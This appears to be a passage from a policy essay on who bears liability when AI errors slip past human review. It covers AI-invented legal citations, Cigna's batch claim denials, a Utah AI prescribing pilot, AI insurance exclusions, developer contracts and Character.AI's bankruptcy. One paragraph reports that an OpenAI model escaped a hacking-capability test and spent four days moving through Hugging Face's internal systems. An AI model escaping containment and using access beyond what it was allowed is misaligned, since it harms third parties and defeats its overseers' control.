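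Lawyers also have trouble passing responsibility on, unlike the hardware chain that could reduce its damages by hiring a contractor. In the ruling Barago describes, the lawyers claimed that a law clerk had mistakenly filed an earlier version of the brief. The court called this a "blame game" and ordered the lawyers and their firms to pay the other side's fees. In Canada, the Alberta Court of Appeal held a lawyer ultimately responsible for false citations in a document that an outside contractor had drafted.

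### Why rising case counts do not settle the matter

Courts have sanctioned lawyers for AI errors in filings more often and more severely since 2023, yet the number of recorded cases keeps rising. This rise alone doesn't show that the threat of punishment fails to make lawyers check, because the number depends on how many filings use AI, how many of those contain errors that nobody removed, and how many of the errors a court notices and writes about.

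Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 1 percent contain a false citation. Courts catch a tenth of those, so the database gains 100 cases. The next year lawyers file 400,000 such briefs, but they check more carefully because they fear sanctions, and only 0.5 percent contain a false citation. Courts now catch a fifth of those, so the database gains 400 cases. That is four times as many as the year before, even though each brief is half as likely to contain a false citation.

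AI use has clearly grown. One in five complaints filed in American federal courts now contains AI-generated text, and lawsuits by people without lawyers have nearly doubled since ChatGPT became popular, according to a study described in The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*. Detection has probably improved too, since lawyers now look for AI errors in their opponents' briefs, and Charlotin has built an automated checker and published its reports on some filings.

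Nobody knows how many court filings are AI-assisted, so nobody can calculate the share that contain false citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that some 633,000 civil cases were pending in American federal courts in 2025, and many produce several filings. A few hundred lawyers caught filing false citations in a year could be a tiny fraction of those who use AI or a large fraction of those who use it carelessly.

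Checking may also have become harder. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. About 25 percent of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. A lawyer who spent the same time checking each brief could therefore miss more errors than before.

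People who represent themselves are a rough comparison group for lawyers, because courts can penalise them but they have no licence to lose. If professional discipline were making lawyers much more careful, lawyers' share of the cases should fall. In Langham's figures, lawyers accounted for 208 of 524 American cases in 2025 (40 percent) and 256 of 668 in 2026 (38 percent). This slight fall is poor evidence that discipline has a strong effect, but it doesn't rule one out, because lawyers may have taken up AI faster than other people did.

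The figures show that hundreds of lawyers a year still file citations they have not properly checked, despite a clear duty to check and a great deal of publicity. Some tell the court they lacked the time.

### Sullivan & Cromwell and changes in checking

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of liquidators for the Prince Group. Nine days later partner Andrew Dietderich wrote to the judge to apologise for AI-invented citations and other errors in the motion. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that Dietderich took personal responsibility under the court's version of Rule 11.

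Sullivan & Cromwell had trained its lawyers before giving them AI tools, had told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and had a separate procedure for reviewing citations. In a letter quoted in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026), the firm admitted that the lawyers had not followed the AI policy and that the citation review had missed the errors. The firm had to make roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related documents, some of them to ordinary human mistakes.

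The Star's *AI 'hallucinations' created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) reports that some of the AI errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion came to light through Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing law firm. This is evidence against *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers Who Will Own the Failure*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, which treats the episode as proof that no human review can reliably catch AI errors and that a signature only assigns blame. Boies Schiller's lawyers had a reason to check the motion, since their client stood to gain if it looked unreliable. Sullivan & Cromwell's staff had the skill and resources to make the same checks before filing, though the emergency would have left them less time.

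Other firms have promised to do better after a mistake. In November 2025 a federal judge in Oregon decided not to sanction the law firm Buchalter, according to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame for hallucinations*. One of its lawyers had accepted responsibility, and the firm had taken remedial steps and pledged to educate its staff. Morgan & Morgan reminded its more than 1,000 lawyers that they could lose their jobs for citing fictitious cases. Courts sometimes impose changes themselves. The Ninth Circuit's suspension order also required the lawyers' firm to certify its filings for two years.

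These are changes in policy, and Sullivan & Cromwell already had good policies. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief with made-up quotations. When he learned of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself but did not sanction the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff.

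This case gives firms a reason to write a policy and hold a training session, which cost less than having a second lawyer check every brief. Mock jurors were similarly lenient towards radiologists who had a record of a second reading. However, a written policy does not always help. Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors In Taco TM Beef* reports that a Connecticut judge fined a lawyer who had expressed remorse and promised to change how he verified his work.

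A lawyer's conduct after the error also affects the penalty. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases and found that lawyers who promptly admitted the problem suffered serious consequences much less often than those who misled the court or blamed others. The prospect of leniency encourages lawyers to correct false citations before a judge relies on them, but it also gives them a little less reason to check beforehand.

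Some states now want people who sign court filings to vouch explicitly for their citations. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules so that signers must verify in the filing that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Demir describes similar proposals in California and Texas. Signing an extra sentence takes no more effort than signing the brief, but it makes it harder for signers to excuse themselves by saying they didn't know about the duty.

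Software could make the duty easier to meet. Liu and colleagues tested a system that used GPT-5 to search legal databases. It caught every non-existent citation, 97 percent of citations whose case name did not match, and 84 percent of those in which a real case did not support the argument. Its overall scores imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so a lawyer would still have to check the citations it flagged.

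Using two AI systems also helps to some extent. Demir had models choose a cited case's holding from a list that sometimes left out the right answer. The number of wrong citations fell by half when Demir accepted one model's choice only if a model of another type agreed. Both models agreed on the remaining errors, which fits the warning in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI systems can share mistakes.

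### Cigna's batches of rejected claims

American health insurers employ doctors to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. In a 2023 investigation published by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported from internal company records that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor had rejected about 60,000 in a month.

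Cigna's PXDX system compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that the company considers acceptable for it. Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023) explains that when the two do not match, the system flags the claim and a doctor signs off on the rejection as part of a batch. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit a batch of 50, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

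This description fits a set of simple rules better than modern AI. Cigna adopted the system more than ten years before the investigation, and matching codes against a list does not require machine learning. The case is still relevant because the doctors' role was to review a machine's recommendation, and they would not have had more time to do so if the machine had been more sophisticated.

Insurance laws and regulations require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. California's rules call for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to the complaint described in The Hospitalist. Cigna seems to have considered the legal risk when it designed the system. A former official who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that the team thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers then approved it.

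Cigna disputes this account and called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said it built the system to pay for certain routine screenings faster by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. In court, it argued that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PXDX works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Fast approvals raise little concern because the patient gets the money. The dispute is over rejections, and an average of 1.2 seconds is too short to open a file.

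Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed parts of the case to proceed. These included claims of unfair competition and of breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the interests of the people whose benefits Cigna administers, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Cigna's own terms counted against it because they required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but let the patients try to plead them again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

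In August 2026 the case was still far from trial. *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026), a joint court filing, shows that the two sides were gathering evidence and had agreed to seek more time. No court has decided whether the reviews were lawful. The defendants are two Cigna companies, not the doctors who signed, so the business that set up the process would pay any damages. But possibly having to pay years after the rejections gives a company only a weak reason to slow its doctors down.

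### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is allowing an AI to take over a doctor's decision in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a state-approved pilot began on 5 October 2026, in which software from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision after the AI has made it. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

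Responsibility will probably shift as the physician's role changes, unless the terms of the state's approval assign it differently. During the first stage, the physician authorises the treatment, so an injured patient could bring an ordinary malpractice claim, which the physician's malpractice insurance would normally cover. Nolla could also be liable for its own negligence, or vicariously if it employs the physician.

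For the 101st through 500th patients, the AI issues the prescription before the physician sees it. The physician could still be negligent by reviewing it carelessly or too late, but would be hard to hold liable for harm that occurred before the review. Nolla becomes the more natural defendant. Once sampling begins, no physician will have looked at most patients' cases, so a claim by one of those patients would have to concern the software, the sampling or the company's decision to rely on them.

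An insurance policy that covers a physician's own professional acts may not cover harm from a prescription that no physician saw. In that case, Nolla would need insurance for the AI's decisions, as IDx-DR has for its diagnoses. Without it, a patient's compensation would depend on the company's assets.

The staged checks are good at finding common errors but much worse at finding rare ones. If the AI prescribed wrongly for one patient in 20, the physician would expect to see five mistakes among the first 100 patients. If it made a dangerous choice for one patient in 1,000, the physician would have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one in the first 100 patients and a 39 percent chance in the first 500. Even a perfect record over 500 patients would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.6 percent.

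Limiting the AI to a short list of skin treatments makes such rare mistakes less harmful, and that protection remains after the physician stops checking each case. The state's conditions determine the amount of human review. If liability were the only constraint, Nolla could reduce that review as soon as the expected claims cost less than the physician.

### Time, evidence and the power to refuse

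The same word, "review", covers very different jobs in these cases. Cigna's row in the table follows the investigation's account, which the company disputes.

| Reviewer | Time for each decision | Access to the evidence | Power to refuse | Who gains from speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer signing a brief | Usually hours or days, less in an emergency | Can look up and read the cited decisions | Can delete a citation or decline to sign | Lawyer, firm and sometimes client |
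| Cigna doctor | 1.2 seconds on average | Could reject claims without opening the file | Formally had to approve the rejection | Cigna |
| Utah physician, first 100 patients | Depends on workload | Sees every case | Can stop a prescription | Nolla and patients |
| Utah physician, patients 101 to 500 | Depends on workload | Sees every case afterwards | Can correct a prescription, but not prevent it | Nolla and patients |
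| Utah physician, later patients | Depends on workload | Sees a sample | Can correct sampled cases and report patterns | Nolla and patients |

Most lawyers in Charlotin's database chose when to use AI, could look up the decisions it cited, and could refuse to file what they had not verified. Blaming them is fair, and a heavier or more certain penalty could lead them to spend longer checking. People without a lawyer are less able to check. Liu and colleagues note that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases.

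Even a lawyer may have little time to check a brief before signing it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct. The judge fined two of them $3,000, though it is unclear whether that was each or in total, and spared the local lawyer. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he accepted responsibility for its errors. He could have refused to sign it, but he had less opportunity to check it than his colleagues.

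The doctor who rejected 60,000 claims in a month could not have reviewed them all. At five minutes each, the reviews would have taken 5,000 hours, and a month has fewer than 750. The doctor could have refused to sign the batches, or opened a few files and questioned the rest, but only Cigna could have hired enough doctors to read every file. Punishing only the doctor would come close to creating a moral crumple zone, although a doctor who knowingly signs unread files is also at fault.

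If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review of a claim costs Cigna $12.50. The tests on the PXDX list typically cost a few hundred dollars each, and former employees said Cigna knew many patients would pay the bill instead of appealing. Liability would make reading the files worthwhile for Cigna only if the expected legal cost of each unread rejection exceeded the $12.50 plus whatever Cigna expected to save by refusing valid claims.

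## Insurance policies, contracts and company accounts

The legal cost of an unread claim matters less to a company if the company won't pay it. An insurer may cover the damages, a contract may pass them to another company, or the company may run out of money before paying them.

### Three exclusions for generative AI

Most American businesses buy commercial general liability insurance. It pays when a business injures someone, damages property, or causes what insurers call "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation. Most of these policies do not mention AI, so they may cover the harm it causes. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). An insurer that has not priced the risk from AI charges businesses the same whether they use it carefully or not.

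In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording that most general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives its parent company's description of three of them. Applied to the hardware chain's agent, they would work roughly like this:

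| Exclusion | Cover it removes | Customer poisoned by the heater | Agent defames a rival shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | No cover | No cover |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Cover remains | No cover |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the separate cover for products and completed work | No cover under that part | No effect |

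None of them would have mattered to Air Canada. Jake Moffatt lost only money, and general liability insurance does not normally pay for that.

CG 40 47 excludes coverage for harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a model trained on data that can create content or responses. The chain's agent clearly fits that definition. If the employee had read the answer about the heater and carelessly let it through, the insurer would want to attribute the injury to the AI. The customer and the chain would want to attribute it to the employee, whose carelessness the policy still covers. Courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so the customer and the chain may lose that argument. Still, the exclusion gives an injured person a financial reason to blame the human overseeing the AI.

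W. R. Berkley, another insurer, has filed a much wider exclusion for specialist policies. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, reports that the exclusion applies to a company's internal AI policies and its training of employees. Insurance with this exclusion would also not cover a claim that the chain had trained its reviewer badly.

Many insurers have sought approval for these exclusions, but there is less evidence that they use them. More than 60 filed for them in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. It also cites a news report from April that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests. But an approved exclusion has no effect until an insurer adds it to a policy, and AIG said it had no current plans to use the one it filed. ISO's forms appear in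 more than 80 percent of American property and casualty policies, yet the research organisation RAND had no data in September on how many insurers had adopted the AI exclusions, as Hinton notes. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that in October the chief executive of Marsh, an insurance broker, was still warning that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

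CSIS also reproduces a table of 14 AI risks and eight types of corporate insurance, which marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This count overstates the gap in coverage, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover each risk. For example, product liability insurance isn't expected to cover discrimination in hiring, but employment insurance still does.

### Rich and poor deployers without cover

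An exclusion moves the loss from the insurer back to the deployer. Suppose the hardware chain has $50 million in assets, and its agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing injuries that cost $5 million. Competent reviewers would halve that chance for $20,000 a year. Suppose also that a small company with $200,000 in assets runs the same agent at the same risk.

| Deployer | Yearly value of the reviewers to the deployer | Hires them? | Most the victims can collect |
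|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, silent cover | $0 | No | $5 million |
| Chain, AI excluded | $25,000 | Yes | $5 million |
| Small company, silent cover | $0 | No | $5 million |
| Small company, AI excluded | $1,000 | No | $200,000 |

The table assumes that silent cover pays the whole loss and that the premium stays the same whatever the deployer does. Under those assumptions, the exclusion makes the chain's customers safer but not the small company's customers, who also lose the insurer that would have paid them. A small business may not notice the new exclusion when it renews its policy, and if so it will be no more careful than before.

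The chain might also respond by buying a filter or switching the agent off. CSIS expects many businesses to rule out activities they cannot insure, partly because customers often refuse to work with uninsured suppliers.

Lawmakers could require insurance for risky uses of AI, as LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends for certain applications. This would help fund the small company's promises, but it would improve the company's supervision only if the premium depended on its precautions. Cost is another difficulty. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for businesses could harm the people it is meant to protect because of the cost of insurance.

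### Policies written for AI

A few insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered a policy called aiSure since 2018. It agrees with the customer on a target for the system, such as an error rate, and pays if the system does worse. Armilla covers hallucinations, underperformance and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing policy types.

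Insurers attach conditions to some of this cover. Munich Re evaluated one mortgage-screening AI tool that it insures, and Beazley's underwriters ask customers structured questions about how they govern their AI. A policy like aiSure also gives customers a reason to keep logs, because they would need a record of the system's errors to show that it had missed its target. As CSIS describes them, however, none of these policies requires the customer to have a person review the AI's output, and a model can satisfy aiSure by meeting its target without such review.

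The companies that most need cover may have trouble buying it. AXA XL's AI endorsement protects companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an insurer can more easily verify a customer's testing and data when the customer controls the model. The hardware chain bought its agent from a developer, so the endorsement would not protect it.

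Marketing can also make insurance cover look broader than it is. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It counts a threat as covered if an insurer's public description names it, and calls the result an upper bound because the contract might still exclude a particular claim. The wording of older policies can also limit cover unexpectedly. For example, a cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what an AI agent does by itself.

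Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, recommends that insurers consider how autonomous an agent is and how much authority its owner has delegated to it. These are sensible factors to base premiums on, because an insurer can check an agent's permissions more easily than whether its supervisor is paying attention.

### Insurers as safety regulators

Fire insurance offers a precedent for the view that insurers can make AI safer. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became the basis of building law across the country. Insurers reinforced the codes by setting premiums according to how strictly each community enforced them. CSIS argues that insurers could do the same for AI if they had something to measure.

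Insurers so far have little claims data on AI. RAND's researchers examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI and 249 lawsuits. According to Hinton, 599 of the incidents concerned misinformation and deepfakes, and 150 of the lawsuits were about intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Only 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits concerned anything else. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) points out that companies that merely use AI rarely appear in the data. An insurer trying to price cover for the hardware chain's agent would find almost no similar claims.

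An insurer that wants to reward supervision has to know how many comparable systems were in use, which of them had reviewers, and how often the reviewed ones failed. A longer list of incidents would not be enough, because it would contain only failures. Insurers rarely collect the other information. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in its market found that underwriters gathered little information about customers' use of AI. CSIS lists "human-in-the-loop discipline" among the things a customer knows and the insurer does not.

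Insurers may also already be paying for AI's mistakes without learning from them. Allianz reported in November 2026 that confirmed AI losses were still fairly low, but many were filed under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and most insurers had no way to track them. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) quotes the head of Allianz's AI claims centre, who called the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg", but nobody can check this until insurers record AI's part in each claim.

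The cost of a typical claim is just as unclear. CSIS cites losses ranging from Air Canada's C$812 to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the AI developer Anthropic, and attributes them all to systems that confidently generate false content. But Anthropic's settlement was over its use of pirated books, and another of the losses came from a fraud in which criminals used deepfakes. An insurer would learn more by separating these losses by cause than by averaging them.

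Cyber insurance is the usual comparison for AI insurance, but people draw different lessons from it. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that "silent cover" already exists, meaning that current policies cover some AI losses without mentioning them, and that AI insurance should grow the way cyber insurance grew into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are critical of what cyber insurers did for security. In their account, which CSIS summarises, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and reimbursed customers' ransom payments, which may have helped to finance further attacks. Both views can be right, because insurers can sell a great deal of cover without making their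 customers more careful.

The amount of cover is also small. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says cover in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. One obstacle is that thousands of companies depend on the same few models, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

That obstacle gives insurers, but not their customers, one reason to value human reviewers. Suppose 1,000 insured companies use the same model and the same filter, and one fault gets past the filter at all of them, costing each $20,000. The insurer owes $20 million. If each company also had a reviewer who caught half of these errors, the insurer would owe about $10 million. Each company would consider only its own average saving of $10,000, but the insurer would value having a defence that does not fail at every company at once. It would need to know, though, that the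 reviewers were really checking the model's work.

### What developers promise their customers

A deployer's contract with the company that built the model may limit how much of its losses it can recover. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what a business customer paid it over the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. Suppose the hardware chain pays its developer $100,000 a year and owes an injured customer $5 million. Even if the model alone caused the injury, the chain could recover at most $100,000 under such a contract, or 2 percent of its loss. Developers also typically give no warranty of performance.

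According to CSIS, large customers routinely accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a few companies sell the most capable models.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to indemnify customers against some intellectual property claims. It makes sense for developers to bear this risk, because a deployer's reviewer cannot tell from an answer whether the developer trained its model on pirated books. Microsoft protects customers who build on OpenAI's models only if they use safeguards such as content filters, so its indemnity encourages technical precautions. CSIS lists death, injury, defamation and employment discrimination among the harms these indemnities exclude.

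For those harms, the deployer, which employs the reviewer, usually bears the loss. This helps oversight, but only to a limited extent, because the deployer cannot retrain the model, and the developer, which can, has promised the deployer almost nothing.

Developers' rules also call for human review:

| Developer | Rule | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (October 2025) | No automation of high-stakes decisions without human review | Sensitive areas such as employment, credit and medicine |
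| Anthropic (September 2025) | A qualified professional must review advice or decisions before they are final | Consumer-facing uses in fields such as law, healthcare and insurance |
| Google (December 2024) | No automated decisions that seriously harm individual rights without human supervision | High-risk fields such as employment, housing and finance |

Anthropic's rule comes closest to requiring meaningful oversight because it specifies who must review a decision and when, but it sets no minimum review time. Cigna's doctors were qualified professionals who reviewed claims before the decisions were final, yet they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

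A developer can cut off a deployer that breaks a contract clause requiring human review, but it can seldom tell whether a person really read the output. The clause is more useful to the developer after an accident, when it can argue that the deployer broke its promise. The deployer can prepare for that argument by appointing a reviewer and keeping a record, even if the reviewer has no time to read the output.

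These terms don't bind anyone outside the contract. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had moved through its internal systems for most of four days. OpenAI then acknowledged that the intruder was its own AI, which had escaped from a test of its hacking ability. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the AI's actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper. According to the paper, Hugging Face had little leverage because it had no contract with OpenAI. Without a contract, it also faced no contractual cap on OpenAI's liability.

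### Mobley v. Workday

A job applicant is not a party to the contract between an employer and its software supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination rather than the employers.

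Workday argued that it only supplied the tools and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley argue that it had acted as the employers' agent. He had alleged that employers let the software reject applicants, a job they traditionally do themselves. If he proves this, Workday could be directly liable under discrimination law, regardless of its contracts with employers.

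In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which lets other applicants over 40 join. This preliminary ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies. CSIS still described the case as a live test in its 2026 paper. It presented Workday as a deployer, but Workday was the vendor. The case matters here because the claim was brought against the software's maker rather than the companies that used it.

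Workday can change its software for every employer at once, so the threat of damages from the case gives it a reason to test for bias. It also has a reason to show that employers make the final decision, because the agency argument depends on employers having delegated that decision to Workday. It could do that by requiring recruiters to read each application before rejecting it, or by adding a button that lets them reject 500 at once without reading them.

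Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue. Reading them at one minute each would have taken about 18 million hours. Divided among thousands of employers over several years, that work would have been possible, but employers would have had to decide it was worth paying for.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe how it might fail, because investors can sue if it hides an important risk. Anthropic filed a preliminary version of this disclosure, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warns that losses from a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity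 or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Smaller losses can already exceed a developer's insurance. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of that settlement. Both developers have reportedly explored captives, which are insurance companies that a business owns and funds itself. The business still bears its own losses, so it keeps its incentive to be careful, but a captive adds little money for victims unless it buys cover from outside insurers.

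*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, so it could afford the $1.5 billion settlement, which was a little over 1 percent of that. For ordinary claims, Anthropic is like the chemical company that could pay for the whole accident, and it has every financial reason to prevent the harm. For a catastrophe that caused $1 trillion of harm, it is more like the small company that could pay for only part of the damage. Its cash would cover about 13 percent of the damages, and its shares, which might otherwise be worth far more than its cash, would presumably collapse. It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Most of that is not yet due, but if Anthropic failed, its suppliers could claim some of the same money as the victims.

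Sellers reports that the prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities. If these cover intellectual property, like the indemnities in developers' standard terms, one adverse ruling could bring claims from many customers at once. Such indemnities would give Anthropic a strong reason to avoid infringement, but it has no similar contractual reason to prevent a customer's agent from giving dangerous advice about a heater.

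Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sufficiently large stake can sue to enforce this duty, so a person injured by the company's AI cannot rely on it as a substitute for liability.

Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that additional safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes. This matches what Kulveit and colleagues predict about competition, but it is weak evidence about what Anthropic will do, since lawyers include every plausible risk in such disclosures. Mowshowitz instead thinks the filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Fear of investor lawsuits can make a company disclose a danger without making it employ anyone to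 watch for it.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to artificial companions. It announced bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval.

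People with injury claims are usually among the last to be paid in an American bankruptcy. Lenders with security over the company's assets are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy itself and certain protected debts. Injured people share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors, so even a valid claim can be worth little. Suppose lenders and costs took $12 million of the $32 million, and the remaining creditors were owed $200 million. Each would receive 10 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim would get $500,000. All of these figures except the $32 million are hypothetical.

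Families may have other sources of money. Character.AI's liability insurance might pay some claims directly, depending on the policy. Some families also sued Google, and in 2025 a federal judge let claims against Google proceed in a case over a 14-year-old's death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' cases on undisclosed terms. A family that had already received its settlement would be in a much better position than one still waiting to sue.

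Google's deal with Character.AI also shows how money can leave a company before claims arrive. In August 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and much of the money went to shareholders. The mother of the 14-year-old sued two months later. The deal had an obvious commercial purpose, and nothing in this sequence shows that anyone arranged it to avoid liability, but the effect on a later claimant is similar to what it would be if someone had.

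The lawsuits may have contributed to Character.AI's failure through legal fees, settlements and bad publicity. But the company also had to pay for the computing behind every conversation, had lost its founders, and faced much larger competitors. In November 2025 it stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which would have driven some users away. That restriction may have been a response to the lawsuits, or to pressure from regulators and parents. Separating these causes would require comparing the company's legal costs with its operating losses in the months before it filed.

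The restriction on minors may be the more important effect for safety. Like Air Canada, Character.AI reduced a danger by withdrawing part of its service, without needing a human supervisor to read teenagers' conversations. Character.AI says that the app will keep running under its new owner after the bankruptcy, and that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not be transferred. In bankruptcy sales, courts often let the buyer take the business free of old claims. The new owner would then be liable for harm it causes in future, while earlier victims would have to seek compensation from the proceeds of the sale.

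### Records that could show real supervision

Sullivan & Cromwell had an AI policy and training, so it would have done well on an insurer's questionnaire. Its accounts and its contracts with AI suppliers would also have shown nothing wrong, because the failure was in checking one motion.

The software that reviewers use often holds better evidence, such as how long each item stayed open, how many items a reviewer handled in an hour, and how often the reviewer rejected one. Cigna's 1.2-second figure came from internal records of this kind. An insurer could ask for these figures, and for the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, before setting a premium. A developer could make the same request before letting a customer use its model for medical or hiring decisions.

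Liability gives companies a reason not to collect these figures. If the hardware chain tests its reviewer and finds that he or she catches 20 percent of errors, an injured customer's lawyer may be able to obtain the result and use it to show the jury that the chain knew most errors were getting through. If the chain never runs the test, it can show the jury its written policy and its log of approvals.

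## Laws that decide who answers, and their effect on oversight

Lawmakers can weaken a company's incentive not to test its reviewers by deciding who pays for harm and which defenses courts accept, and by requiring companies to keep records and hand them over. Most AI laws of this kind are so new that their effects on oversight can only be predicted so far. New York City's hiring law is the exception, because researchers have checked how employers responded to it.

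| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Requires competent overseers for high-risk AI |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Makes software makers pay for harm from defects |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault caused the harm |
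| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with the main rules planned for the second half of 2027 | Makes an authorised company answer for a self-driving car |
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously |
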